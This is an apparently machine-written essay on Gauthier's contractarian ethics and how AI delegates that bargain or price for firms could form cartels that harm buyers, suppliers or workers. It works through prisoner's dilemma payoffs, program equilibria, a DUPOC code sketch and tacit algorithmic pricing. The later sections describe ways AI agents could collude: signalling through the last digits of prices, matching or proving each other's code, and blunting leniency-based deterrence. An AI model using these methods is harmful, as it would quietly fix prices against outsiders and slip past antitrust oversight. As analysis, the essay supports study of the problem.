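# Cooperating AI Delegates as Cartels Against Outsiders

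## Agents that keep agreements, and the people their agreements leave out

An AI delegate is an AI agent that bargains, bids or sets prices on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. Suppose two firms sell the same product to the same customers, and each has a delegate set its prices to earn as much as possible. If the delegates compete, each has reason to undercut the other, so neither firm earns very much. Both firms earn more if the delegates can agree on a higher price and rely on each other to stick to it. The extra money comes from the buyers, who had no say in the agreement.

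Economists call competitors who jointly set prices, output, bids or market shares a cartel. The buyers are outsiders because the agreement affects them but they are not a party to it. The case is awkward for moral philosophy because the delegates have done much of what one well-known theory of ethics recommends. They have found an arrangement that benefits both sides, and each has kept to it when cheating would have been more profitable. The philosopher David Gauthier gave that theory its most complete modern form, and it is far from clear how he could object to what the two delegates did.

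### The sellers' dilemma

Rival sellers have trouble cooperating because they face a prisoner's dilemma, a game that theorists have studied since 1950. Early that year, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later recast it as a story about prison sentences to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists at Stanford, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

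In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, Pettit describes a district attorney who offers two prisoners the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves the full term. If both confess, each serves three quarters of it. If both stay silent, each serves a quarter of it on a lesser charge. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve three times as long as they would have if both had stayed silent. Pettit reduces this structure to two conditions. Each player has a dominant option, meaning one that is better for that player whatever the other chooses, and both do worse when both take it than when neither does.

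Companies' dealings over prices and markets are on Pettit's list of everyday cases. A small example shows why they belong there. Two sellers supply an identical good. The price equals 140 minus the total number of units they put on the market, so every extra unit pulls the price down by 1. Each unit costs 20 to make, and each delegate chooses whether its principal will make 30 units or 40. (It is simpler to let the delegates choose quantities and have the price follow. Holding back supply is how they raise it.)

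When each seller produces 30 units, the total is 60 and the price is 80. Each makes a profit of 60 per unit, or 1,800 in all. When each produces 40, the price drops to 60 and each makes 40 per unit, or 1,600. If one produces 40 and the other 30, the price is 70 and both make 50 per unit, so the larger producer earns 2,000 and the smaller one 1,500. The table lists A's profit first in each box.

| | B makes 30 | B makes 40 |
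|---|---|---|
| **A makes 30** | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,500, 2,000 |
| **A makes 40** | 2,000, 1,500 | 1,600, 1,600 |

If B makes 30, A earns 2,000 by making 40 and 1,800 by making 30. If B makes 40, A earns 1,600 by making 40 and 1,500 by making 30. Making 40 is therefore dominant for A, and also for B, because the payoffs are symmetric. Yet when both make 40, each earns 200 less than if both had made 30. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 as the cooperative choice and 40 as the defection.

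Pettit thinks the delegates can't escape the dilemma by talk alone. While the payoffs stay the same, each delegate can promise to make 30 and then make 40, so a promise helps only if the delegate making it puts some weight on keeping it. It also doesn't help that a delegate is, in a sense, selfless. Pettit imagines prisoners who care only about each other's sentences, and shows that the district attorney can still get two confessions by rewording her offer. The dilemma arises because the players pursue different ends, as two delegates working for rival principals do.

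Sellers usually meet again next week, and when a series of dilemmas has no known end, each can cooperate as long as the other does and punish any lapse. Pettit concludes that true two-party dilemmas are probably quite rare in real life. But a seller that limits its output for this reason is only protecting its future profits. It would produce 40 units if it knew that this sale was the last, whereas Gauthier wanted cooperation that would hold even then.

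### Choosing what kind of agent to be

In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), Gauthier supposes that a self-interested agent can choose how it makes decisions as well as what it does in each case. A straightforward maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected payoff for itself. A constrained maximizer keeps to a mutually beneficial joint strategy with others it expects to do the same, even when defecting would give it a higher payoff. These labels come from his later book, but he makes the same argument in the 1983 lecture, using an egoist and a conditional cooperator.

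With the sellers' numbers, the argument runs as follows. Suppose that each delegate can correctly tell what kind of agent the other is. Two constrained maximizers each make 30 units and earn 1,800. When a constrained maximizer meets a straight one, both make 40 and earn 1,600. A constrained maximizer therefore earns as much as a straight one would against a straight maximizer, and 200 more against a constrained one. The straight maximizer never earns the 2,000 it would get by making 40 units against a delegate that makes 30, because no delegate that recognises it will make only 30. Gauthier concludes that a self-interested agent would choose to become a conditional cooperator, and he calls this choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

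Gauthier means the argument to hold even for someone who faces such a dilemma once in a lifetime, so reputation and fear of retaliation play no part in it. It depends heavily, however, on agents recognizing each other's dispositions. A constrained maximizer that mistakes a straight maximizer for another constrained one makes 30 against the other's 40 and earns 1,500, the worst figure in the table. Gauthier grants that whether cooperators can tell dispositions apart well enough is an empirical question. His argument requires translucency, which means that they can do so with some errors but better than by guessing.

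Critics have also attacked the inference from a rational disposition to a rational act. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) argues that a disposition can be worth having even though the act it produces is not rational at the time. With the other seller already committed to 30, a seller does 200 better by making 40, and Gauthier himself defines rational choice as the fullest satisfaction of one's present preferences. If something like an internal mechanism forces the constrained maximizer to cooperate whatever it then prefers, its cooperation looks neither rational nor voluntary. If it has instead come to prefer cooperating with its own kind, it is maximizing again and nothing constrains it. MacIntosh thinks the second reading is right, though it means giving up some of Gauthier's other claims.

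This is a serious problem for a theory of how people should reason. It matters much less for delegates, because the principal is choosing a piece of software. The software has to keep the deal, but nobody has to show that it is rational to do so at the time. MacIntosh says that a person with an unbreakable cooperative disposition has "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally", which sounds paradoxical for a person but fairly ordinary for a firm setting up a program. Part of the objection still applies to delegates. A firm that can replace its delegate after the rival has committed has a strong incentive to do so, and a rival that knows this will hold off committing. So a delegate's reliability is probably worth most to a principal that cannot easily overrule it.

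### Morality as mutual advantage

Gauthier wanted to give morality a foundation, not to advise sellers. He defended mutual-advantage contractarianism, which holds that moral rules are those which self-interested people would each gain by agreeing to and keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces this view to Hobbes and separates it from contractualism, a related Kantian view that begins from respect for persons and requires moral principles that one could justify to each of them. Contractarianism starts from weaker assumptions. Its bargainers are rational, face some scarcity, and can produce more together than apart, but they need not care about one another. *Morals by agreement* starts from the fact that when each person directly maximizes, the result can be worse for everyone than some available alternative, and argues from there to morality as the object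 of a universal agreement. Constrained maximization then explains why it would be rational to comply with such an agreement after making it. The argument is attractive because it should work even on someone who cares about nobody else, which Gauthier describes as "fighting the egoist on his own ground".

Gauthier's illustrations make the project look benign. In one, ten people can buy ten units of a public good. Each unit costs 5 dollars and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1 dollar. If all contribute, each comes out 5 dollars ahead, but each would do even better by letting the others pay, so no one contributes. Here the people who would pay for cooperation are the same ten who would benefit from it. Gauthier also mentions pollution and the tragedy of the commons, and he quotes Russell Hardin's remark that the Prisoner's Dilemma is "the back of the Invisible Hand", meaning that self-interest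 benefits everyone in a perfect market but harms everyone in a dilemma.

### The buyers

The two sellers do not fit that picture, because their failure to cooperate benefits the buyers, who have no entry in the payoff table. The buyers' payoff can be measured by their consumer surplus, which is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. In the example, some buyer would pay nearly 140 for the first unit, and each further unit is worth slightly less to its buyer, down to the going price. The surpluses on all the units add up to the area of a triangle, which is half the square of the number sold. Consumer surplus is therefore 3,200 with 80 units on the market and 1,800 with 60.

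| Outputs | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 60 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 40 and 30 | 70 | 3,500 | 2,450 | 5,950 |
| 30 and 30 | 80 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

When the sellers cut output from 40 units each to 30, they gain 400 between them and the buyers lose 1,400. The buyers still purchase 60 units but pay 20 more for each, which moves 1,200 from them to the sellers. The other 20 units are no longer made. At the old price, those units gave the buyers 200 of surplus and the sellers 800 of profit. This lost 1,000 is a deadweight loss, meaning value that nobody receives because worthwhile trades do not take place. Each missing unit was worth at least 60 to some buyer and would have cost 20 to make.

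Those figures measure the damage relative to the market without the agreement, which already fell short of perfect competition. Under perfect competition, every firm treats the price as fixed and the price falls to cost. Buyers would then take 120 units, and the total would be 7,200. Gauthier holds that such a market would raise none of the problems his theory is meant to solve. With only two sellers, each can move the price, so they face a dilemma and can profit by overcoming it.

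Economics textbooks have long noted that the same game can describe welcome and unwelcome cooperation. Macmillan's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* pairs the cartel with a fishery, where each boat does better by overfishing but the stock may collapse if they all do. Cooperation is difficult to maintain in both cases, which threatens the fish stock but benefits the cartel's customers. Gauthier comes close to this point when he says in passing that we may be thankful if there is "no honour among thieves", and then adds that non-cooperation is harmful in general and "always from the standpoints of those concerned". Those concerned are the prisoners. The district attorney is pleased when they both confess, and the buyers have the same reason to be pleased when both sellers make 40.

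A laboratory experiment, *Conspiracy Against the Public*, gives little reason to expect that the parties to such a deal will hold back out of concern for the people it harms. Its subjects played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in one version a player who defected also contributed to a public good, so cooperation deprived the public of that contribution. The subjects cooperated more when it hurt a third party, although a dislike of harming others should have made collusion harder to sustain. This result fits some sociological theories, which predict that a pair will stick together more firmly when outsiders stand to gain from its falling out. The subjects were people rather than AI agents, but a delegate that counts only its principal's profit has even less reason to hold back.

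Counting the buyers also undermines the standard case for cooperating. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. If only the sellers count, producing 40 each is not Pareto-optimal, because both sellers do better at 30 each. It becomes Pareto-optimal once the buyers count too, because every other combination of outputs leaves the buyers worse off. Moving to 30 each is then no longer an improvement for everyone.

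A utilitarian, who adds up everybody's gains and losses, can object to the missing 1,000. A contractualist can object that the sellers have no way to justify the arrangement to the buyers. A mutual-advantage contractarian can give neither answer, because the bargainers in that theory need not care about the total or about each other. If morality is the cooperation that benefits its parties, the contractarian needs some other reason to call this cooperation wrong. Antitrust law may forbid it, but that does not settle whether it is wrong under the contractarian's theory. Gauthier does have the Lockean proviso, a rule against bettering one's own position by worsening someone else's, but whether a higher price worsens the buyers' position in his sense is open to dispute.

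The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the common complaint that contractarianism leaves out those who can neither add to the gains from cooperation nor threaten to disrupt it, such as the severely disabled, the global poor and animals. The buyers also differ from these groups, because they have money that the sellers want, and any bargain among everyone would have to include them. They are missing only from the bargain between the two sellers, and a contractarian has to explain why the sellers should consider the buyers' interests at all when making it.

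## What separates collusion from other cooperation

Almost every agreement leaves someone out, but most agreements are not cartels. Two bakers who share a delivery van have an agreement, and so does a couple buying a house together. A contractarian who wants to condemn the two sellers but not the bakers or the couple has to find a difference between the cases.

Collusion differs from other cooperation in its harm to outsiders, not in how well the parties cooperate. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine AI agents that negotiate copyright licenses for creators and users, and they name miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the ways such a market could fail. Unlike miscoordination and conflict, which leave the agents' own principals worse off, collusion benefits those principals and counts as a failure only because it harms other people.

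### Finding a definition

Honest competition often harms people, so defining collusion as cooperation that harms outsiders is far too broad. The bakers' van lowers their costs, so they may cut their prices and take customers from a third baker across town. The couple can bid more together than either could alone, which raises the price for everyone else who wanted the house. Even a single firm is a group of people cooperating, and when it makes a better product, its rivals lose money.

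Secrecy doesn't separate collusion from other cooperation either. Many cartels hide because the law punishes them, but the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, announce their output targets to the press. And plenty of secret cooperation is harmless. For example, two firms developing a drug together usually keep their work secret.

*Economic Crime*, an encyclopedia entry on antitrust offenses, describes cartel pricing as an effort by former competitors to mimic the high price and restricted output that a single monopolist would choose. A seller can't do this alone if its customers can buy elsewhere. This description is about sellers, but buyers can collude too. In both cases, competitors give up independent choice, which suggests a working definition: collusion occurs when competitors choose jointly instead of independently, and outsiders fare worse than they would have under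 independent choice.

The relevant outsiders are the people the competitors would otherwise have competed for, usually customers, suppliers or workers. Without that restriction, sharing the van would count as collusion because the third baker loses trade. He loses it because his customers got a better offer, whereas a cartel harms customers because its members stop competing to make them better offers.

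In *Reciprocal Altruism as a Felony* (Michigan Law Review, 1988), Wiley uses "reciprocity" for a firm's strategy of doing something that is profitable only if competing firms do something similar. This is a good rough test for "joint choice". Holding back output pays a seller only if the other seller also holds back, whereas baking better bread pays whatever the rivals do.

### What cartels agree on

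The simplest cartels fix prices. Two hotels' delegates might agree that neither will offer a room for less than 150 dollars, or they might get the same result by agreeing to keep some rooms off the market.

In bid rigging, competitors decide among themselves who will win. The delegates of three road builders could take turns winning a city's repair contracts, with the other two deliberately bidding too high each time. Because the city would receive three bids, it would think the builders were competing.

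Buyers can also collude by rigging an auction. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a small classroom example from the economist Daniel Hamermesh. He auctioned a 20-dollar bill to eight students, with the money to be split evenly if several tied for the highest bid. The students agreed to bid one cent each, for a profit of 2.49 dollars apiece. Seven did, but the eighth bid five cents and made 19.95 dollars. Hamermesh got the class to applaud her as the only one who understood the game. The post objects that she had also shown everyone not to trust her.

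Eight students bidding independently should have pushed the price to within a cent or so of 20 dollars, so their agreement cost the seller, Hamermesh, nearly that much. The defection didn't help him either, because he received five cents and the full ring would have paid him eight. Cheating inside a cartel does little for outsiders unless the other members expect it and start to compete.

Competitors can also divide the market without agreeing on prices. The delegates of two courier firms might agree that one firm will serve only addresses north of the river and the other only addresses south of it. Each firm can then set whatever price it likes, because its customers have no other courier to choose.

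Buyer-side cartels push prices down. Two canneries' delegates might agree on the most they will pay for tomatoes, which makes the growers the outsiders. When buyers do this with labor, it is called wage fixing. For example, two hospitals' recruiting delegates might agree to offer nurses no more than $28 an hour. A nurse who would work for $30, and whose work is worth $45 to the hospital, then turns the job down. This loses $15 of value for each hour she would have worked, and the hospitals treat fewer patients than they could have. Keeping costs low therefore doesn't necessarily make a buyers' cartel good for consumers.

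### Collusion without a conversation

Collusion is explicit when competitors communicate and agree to raise prices together, and tacit when they raise prices together by adjusting to each other without an agreement. For example, two filling stations on opposite sides of a road might each have a delegate that resets the price every hour. One delegate raises its price by five cents and waits. If the other follows, both prices stay up; otherwise, the first delegate returns to its old price and tries again the next day. The delegates never exchange a message, but drivers may pay as much as they would if the stations had explicitly agreed on the price.

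*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) shows when a pattern like this can last. In its example, a player faces Tit for Tat, a rule that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5. If each round matters 90 percent as much as the one before it, always cooperating with Tit for Tat is worth 30 points and always defecting is worth 14. If each round matters only 30 percent as much, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting 5.4, so cooperation collapses. More frequent meetings raise the percentage because the next round comes sooner. Other things equal, delegates that reprice every hour therefore have more reason to hold a high price than shopkeepers who reprice once a month.

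Tacit collusion is hard to tell apart from ordinary business. In *Game Theory and the Legal Analysis of Tacit Collusion*, Yao and DeSanti (1993) point out that competitors in a market with few sellers necessarily know that their decisions depend on one another, so each takes the others' likely reactions into account. This can lead to what lawyers call conscious parallelism, in which firms behave alike without agreeing to. Courts have resisted treating this as illegal in itself.

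It also fits the working definition awkwardly, since each filling station's delegate chooses its own price. Wiley's idea of reciprocity suggests counting this as joint choice anyway, because the higher price is profitable only if the station across the road matches it. Two stations that both raise their prices after the wholesale cost of fuel goes up are not colluding if each would have done so without counting on the other. In practice, an observer will often see only that both prices rose, and will have to guess whether the stations colluded.

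### Harm through prices

A cartel harms people through the prices they pay or receive, and economists treat this differently from harm such as pollution. If a factory's waste kills the fish in a river, the fishermen lose the fish and nobody else gets them. When a price goes up, the seller receives what the buyer loses. Suppose a large new bakery's demand for flour raises the price by 1 dollar a sack. Other bakeries that buy 1,000 sacks between them lose 1,000 dollars and the mills gain 1,000 dollars, which standard welfare economics counts as no net loss.

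The other bakeries may also buy less flour. In a competitive market, society loses almost nothing when they do, because the price is about equal to the cost of producing one more sack. A baker who gives up a sack wasn't getting much more out of it than it cost to make.

Market power changes the calculation. A seller has market power when it can keep its price above the cost of an extra unit without losing all its customers. Raising the price further then causes a deadweight loss, as it did when the two sellers cut their output. Econlib finds the same idea in the old legal phrase "restraint of trade", which it takes to express exactly why economists dislike monopolies and cartels. (Economists know of other exceptions, for instance where people have no way to insure against a price change, but these can arise without any market power.)

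It is no comfort to the buyers that most of what they lost went to somebody else. But a contractarian who takes up their complaint can't simply say that it is wrong to make people worse off by changing prices. That principle would also make it wrong to open the new bakery, or for the couple to outbid everyone for the house.

### Three harder cases

Suppose two carmakers' delegates agree to build a battery plant that neither firm could afford alone. The carmakers are competitors making a joint decision, but their customers can now buy a car that would not otherwise exist. By the working definition, this is not collusion. It would become collusion if the delegates added a clause fixing the prices of cars the firms already sell, since the plant doesn't depend on that clause and customers would be better off without it.

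Joint ventures therefore have to be judged clause by clause. American law forbids price fixing between separate firms but doesn't apply the same rule to decisions within a single firm, so price fixers may arrange their affairs to look like a single entity, as Hovenkamp and Leslie describe in *The Firm as Cartel Manager*. They use the theory of cartels to explain *American Needle*, a case in which the Supreme Court declined to treat the National Football League's teams as one firm when they licensed their logos together.

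A trade union fits the definition. Workers compete for jobs, the union replaces their separate wage bargains with a joint one, and the employer pays more than it would have otherwise. It seems better to accept that "collusion" describes a structure, and that some collusion may be justified, than to exclude unions from the definition just to avoid an unwelcome result. If one employer dominates a town, it can keep wages low by hiring fewer people than it could profitably employ. Once a union sets a minimum wage for the job, hiring fewer people no longer lowers wages, so pay and employment can both rise. In a town with many employers, the same union might raise its members' pay at the expense of people who then can't find work there.

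Whether a buying pool formed by consumers' delegates is collusive depends on where its discount comes from. If 500 households order heating oil together and the supplier saves money by making all the deliveries in one trip, a lower price leaves the supplier no worse off, so there is no collusion. If the pool gets its discount by threatening to take all 500 orders elsewhere, the supplier loses, and the households are colluding under the definition. Society as a whole may still gain if the supplier had been charging well above cost. In the two-seller example, a pool that forced the price down to cost would raise the total value from 6,400 to 7,200. But a very large pool could hold back its own purchases to push the price below the competitive level, as the canneries did with tomatoes, and some oil worth producing would then not be produced.

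Whether an arrangement is collusion and whether it reduces the total are therefore separate questions.

### Dilemmas that outsiders want left unsolved

The two prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma are also a sort of cartel. Each can supply a confession, and the district attorney, acting for the public, offers a shorter sentence in exchange. She gets both confessions if the prisoners compete for her offer, but if they stay silent, they jointly withhold the supply. If they are guilty, their silence cheats the public of most of the punishment they would otherwise have served.

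The public benefits when the accomplices in the prisoner's dilemma fail to cooperate. Axelrod wrote his chapter on promoting cooperation from the players' point of view, but he notes that anyone who wants to stop businesses from fixing prices should do the opposite of what it recommends. He adds that society is lucky that two accomplices are unlikely to face the same situation again soon, because the prospect of future rounds would help them keep quiet. An organized gang can make up for the lack of future rounds by punishing members who talk. Axelrod discusses the gang alongside governments that jail people for not paying their taxes. Both make defection less attractive by threatening punishment, so one has to tell them apart by who benefits when their members cooperate.

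The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised the matter earlier, in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), which argues that many social norms exist because they get people out of dilemmas. Sunstein, in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of the book, credits her with the "important but underappreciated" point that norms or law should sometimes keep people in a dilemma, and he gives the antitrust laws as an example. Piper (1988), in her *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, lists some of the conduct that such norms require, including contributing to the public library, keeping promises, and refusing to desert fellow soldiers or betray a jail buddy. The public benefits from the library but not from the prisoner's loyalty, and the soldiers' loyalty presumably harms their enemies.

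Wiley took the title of his essay from biology, where "reciprocal altruism" means helping others who are likely to return the favor. He finds the phrase odd when applied to price fixing, which involves no self-sacrifice because firms "do it strictly for the money." Price fixing is still a form of reciprocity, and antitrust law makes it a crime.

Outsiders can help keep the dilemma in place. *Trust, Salience and Deterrence* explains that the authorities can break up a criminal partnership by making it profitable for at least one partner to defect, or by making the partners too unsure of one another to rely on the deal. Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment on cartels in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*. When the first member to report a cartel received immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of discovering them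 themselves. The main reason appears to have been distrust, since each member had to worry that another would report first. Delegates that could verify one another's dispositions would have much less reason to fear this.

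## Why delegates that can read one another collude more easily

Distrust stops many cartels from forming, but two sellers can collude without complete trust if they judge each other's dispositions well enough for cooperation to be profitable on average. Gauthier calculated how accurate these judgments must be for people, and his calculation applies equally well to delegates.

### How good the guesses must be

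Gauthier's calculation is for translucent agents, who sometimes misjudge one another. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a similar idea to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would pay them more.

*Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) works through Gauthier's calculation. It rescales the payoffs so that a player who exploits the other gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Joint cooperation gives each player an amount between these, u′, and joint defection gives each a smaller amount, u″. (Esmaeili swaps these two labels.) For the two sellers, 2,000 becomes 1 and 1,500 becomes 0. The 1,800 each earns when both make 30 units becomes 0.6, and the 1,600 each earns when both make 40 becomes 0.2.

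The calculation also needs three probabilities:

- r is the share of constrained maximizers among the delegates that one might meet.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer takes a straight maximizer for one of its own kind, while the straight maximizer recognizes it correctly and exploits it.

A constrained maximizer normally gets u″. With probability rp it meets another constrained maximizer and they recognize each other, which adds u′ − u″. With probability (1 − r)q it meets a straight maximizer that exploits it, and it loses the whole u″. Its expected payoff is therefore

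u″ + rp(u′ − u″) − (1 − r)qu″.

A straight maximizer also normally gets u″. With probability rq it meets a constrained maximizer and exploits it, which adds 1 − u″. Its expected payoff is

u″ + rq(1 − u″).

Constraint pays when the constrained maximizer's figure is the larger one. Cancelling u″ from both and dividing by rq(u′ − u″) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u″)/(u′ − u″) + (1 − r)u″/(r(u′ − u″)).

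The first fraction on the right compares what a player gains by exploiting with what it gains by cooperating. The rest is the loss from meeting straight maximizers, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

With the sellers' numbers, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). So p must be more than 2.5 times q if half of all delegates are constrained, more than 4 times q if a fifth are, and more than 51.5 times q if one in a hundred is. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. When half the delegates are constrained, a constrained one earns 1,670 on average and a straight one earns 1,640. When only a fifth are constrained, both kinds earn 1,616.

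In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, which Gauthier left out. His more serious objection is that Gauthier's argument works only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational actors face each other, he argues, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

The formula shows only part of the difficulty, because it treats r as fixed. If there are only two firms and both are choosing a delegate, the rival's delegate is either constrained or straight. With p still at 0.8 and q at 0.2, average earnings against a straight delegate are 1,580 for a constrained delegate and 1,600 for a straight one. Against a constrained delegate, they are 1,760 for a constrained delegate and 1,680 for a straight one. Each firm therefore wants to match the other's choice, and two firms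 that both start with straight delegates may well keep them.

This problem disappears if q is zero, because a firm then risks nothing by installing a constrained delegate. Gauthier's condition then holds for any positive p and r. Two firms that want to collude therefore have a strong reason to reduce q.

### What software does to the odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even without AI, firms may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate publicly before they act. AI delegates offer several more ways to raise p and lower q.

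Sharing a model is probably the simplest way for delegates to read one another. If two firms license the same AI model, each can learn a good deal about the rival's delegate by testing its own. A firm can still guess wrong, because the two may have given the model different instructions.

Copies may also be able to recognize each other by their behavior. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) describes simulated populations of strategies playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of the strategies trained by artificial evolution developed "handshakes", patterns of play that helped them resist invasion by other strategies. Two pricing delegates could do something similar with the last digits of their prices.

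A delegate's track record helps others predict it if it follows a fixed rule. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) describes a seller that works out its rival's rule by trying each possible price and watching the response. With ten possible prices, this takes at most ten tries, and it costs the seller almost nothing if the algorithms react within seconds. Past prices are less useful for predicting a delegate that behaves well until a large order arrives.

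Attestations are statements, backed by evidence, about how an agent works. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, imagine a "cooperative affidavit" between two institutions. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel, and attach their findings to a signed document that concludes that both will cooperate. Each institution is already set up to cooperate once it knows that the other will, so the affidavit works without being a contract or adding any means of enforcement. For delegates, an attestation would also have to establish that the program a firm shows its rival is the one it runs. Otherwise a straight maximizer could display a cooperative program and run a different one, which would push q up again.

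Gauthier thought it irrational never to learn to detect sincerity in others, because people who don't learn this exclude themselves from the gains of cooperation. A firm has the same reason to pay for better detection. Better detection does seem to make more cooperation possible. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with programs and found that greater transparency increased the cooperation sustainable in equilibrium.

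### Programs that read each other's code

Readable code can reduce q to zero. Philosophers noticed early that readable code was connected to Gauthier's work. *The Visible Hand of Morality* (Danielson, 1988), a review of Gauthier's book, sketched a conditional cooperator in the programming language PROLOG. This player, called Al, cooperates with anyone who is committed to cooperating with Al on the same terms.

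Danielson also built a program he called a reciprocal cooperator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does as well as constrained maximization against its own kind and exploits players that cooperate unconditionally. A firm interested only in profit would presumably prefer it. If the rival held its output to 30 out of habit, this delegate would produce 40.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned the idea into a general theory. Each player submits a program, the programs can read one another's text, and then each one acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. For the two sellers, his simplest program comes to this:

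```
if rival_code == my_code:
    make 30
else:
    make 40
```

If both sellers submit it, the texts match and each earns 1,800. A seller that submits anything else faces a rival producing 40 units and earns at most 1,600. Neither has a reason to switch, even if they meet only once.

In Tennenholtz's own example, two programmers decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public, so the cooperation his program secures seems generous, but sellers can use the same few lines of code to fix a price.

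He also proves, more generally, that programs like this can support any outcome that gives every player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. For each seller that payoff is 1,600, because a seller that makes 40 earns at least 1,600 whatever the other does. The delegates could therefore settle on 1,800 each, or on a lopsided deal in which B always makes 30 and A tosses a coin between 30 and 40, which gives A 1,900 on average and B 1,650. They could also stay at 1,600 each, so readable code makes a cartel possible but not certain.

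Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" because cooperation depends on exact copying. If one firm's programmer adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both delegates make 40. Two firms that buy the same software from one supplier might get identical code without trying, but most rivals would have to agree on the text beforehand.

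Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed this requirement with agents that cooperate on the basis of what they can prove about each other's code. Their approach used an idealized logic of provability, and Critch and colleagues later worked with programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. One of these programs is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". A seller's version would look roughly like this:

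```
def choose_output(rival_code):
    claim = "the rival makes 30 when it faces this program"
    if find_proof(claim, rival_code, max_length=k):
        return 30
    return 40
```

When two of these programs meet, both cooperate, provided that the permitted proof length k is large enough. This isn't obvious, because each will make 30 only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 percent guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

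The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both delegates make 30". If it had a short enough proof, both delegates would find the proof and make 30, so the statement would be true. This if-then claim can be proved from the delegates' code alone. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, which both delegates find, and so both make 30.

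A more trusting program makes 30 unless it can prove that its rival will make 40. By the same reasoning, when two of these programs meet, each proves that the other will make 40, so both make 40. A cartel would therefore do better with the suspicious program.

No rival can exploit DUPOC as long as DUPOC's proof system is sound, because it makes 30 only when it has proved that the rival will too. Its q is therefore zero. Its p depends on how easy the rival's code is to analyze, since without a proof DUPOC won't make 30, even if the rival is built to cooperate. This gives a firm that wants its delegate accepted into a cartel an incentive to keep the delegate's code clear.

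Searching blindly through every possible proof would take far too long, but the search can be almost instant if the programs try the right proof first. It is very difficult to prove much about how a delegate built on a large language model will behave. The firm could avoid this problem by letting the model handle customers and forecasts, and leaving the choice between 30 and 40 to a few readable lines of code. Delegates could also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs, an approach that Oesterheld (2018) developed in *Robust program equilibrium*.

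### What cartels need when they can't read code

Sellers that can't inspect each other have to rely on the threat of future losses to deter cheating. Suppose the two sellers meet every period, and if either ever produces 40 units, both produce 40 from then on. A seller that cheats gains 200 in that period, because it earns 2,000 instead of 1,800. It then loses 200 in every later period, because it earns 1,600 instead of 1,800.

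Let d be the weight a seller gives to the next period relative to the present. The later losses are worth 200d/(1 − d) today, which is at least 200 when d is at least one half. This arrangement therefore fails if either seller values next period's profit at less than half of today's. The weight also accounts for the risk that there won't be a next period, so a seller that puts the chance of another meeting below one half will cheat, however patient it is.

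Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If the rival takes three periods to notice a secret increase in output, the cheating seller collects an extra 200 in each of them. The cube of d must then be at least one half, so d must be at least about 0.79. If the sellers know when the market will end, collusion is even harder to sustain. Rational sellers will both cheat in the last period whatever has happened before, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

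Delegates that read each other's code learn what the others will do before they act, so cheating is detected without delay and no later period is needed to punish it. Cartels could then form where they have usually had trouble, such as among bidders in a one-time auction. Delegates that meet often can also threaten future punishment.

### When rivals can decode a pricing rule

Most sellers don't publish their code, but a rival may be able to work out a pricing algorithm by watching it. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, studies firms that commit to algorithms for a while, can learn their competitors' algorithms over time, and occasionally get to change their own. He concludes that algorithms make collusion easier and, within certain ranges of the model's parameters, "inevitably lead to it".

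A two-day example, adapted from Salcedo's slides to use the two sellers' profits, shows how this works. A's delegate makes 40 on the first day and is set to copy on the second day whatever B made on the first. B knows this and can choose its own algorithm on the first day. Let m be the chance that A can change its algorithm before the second day.

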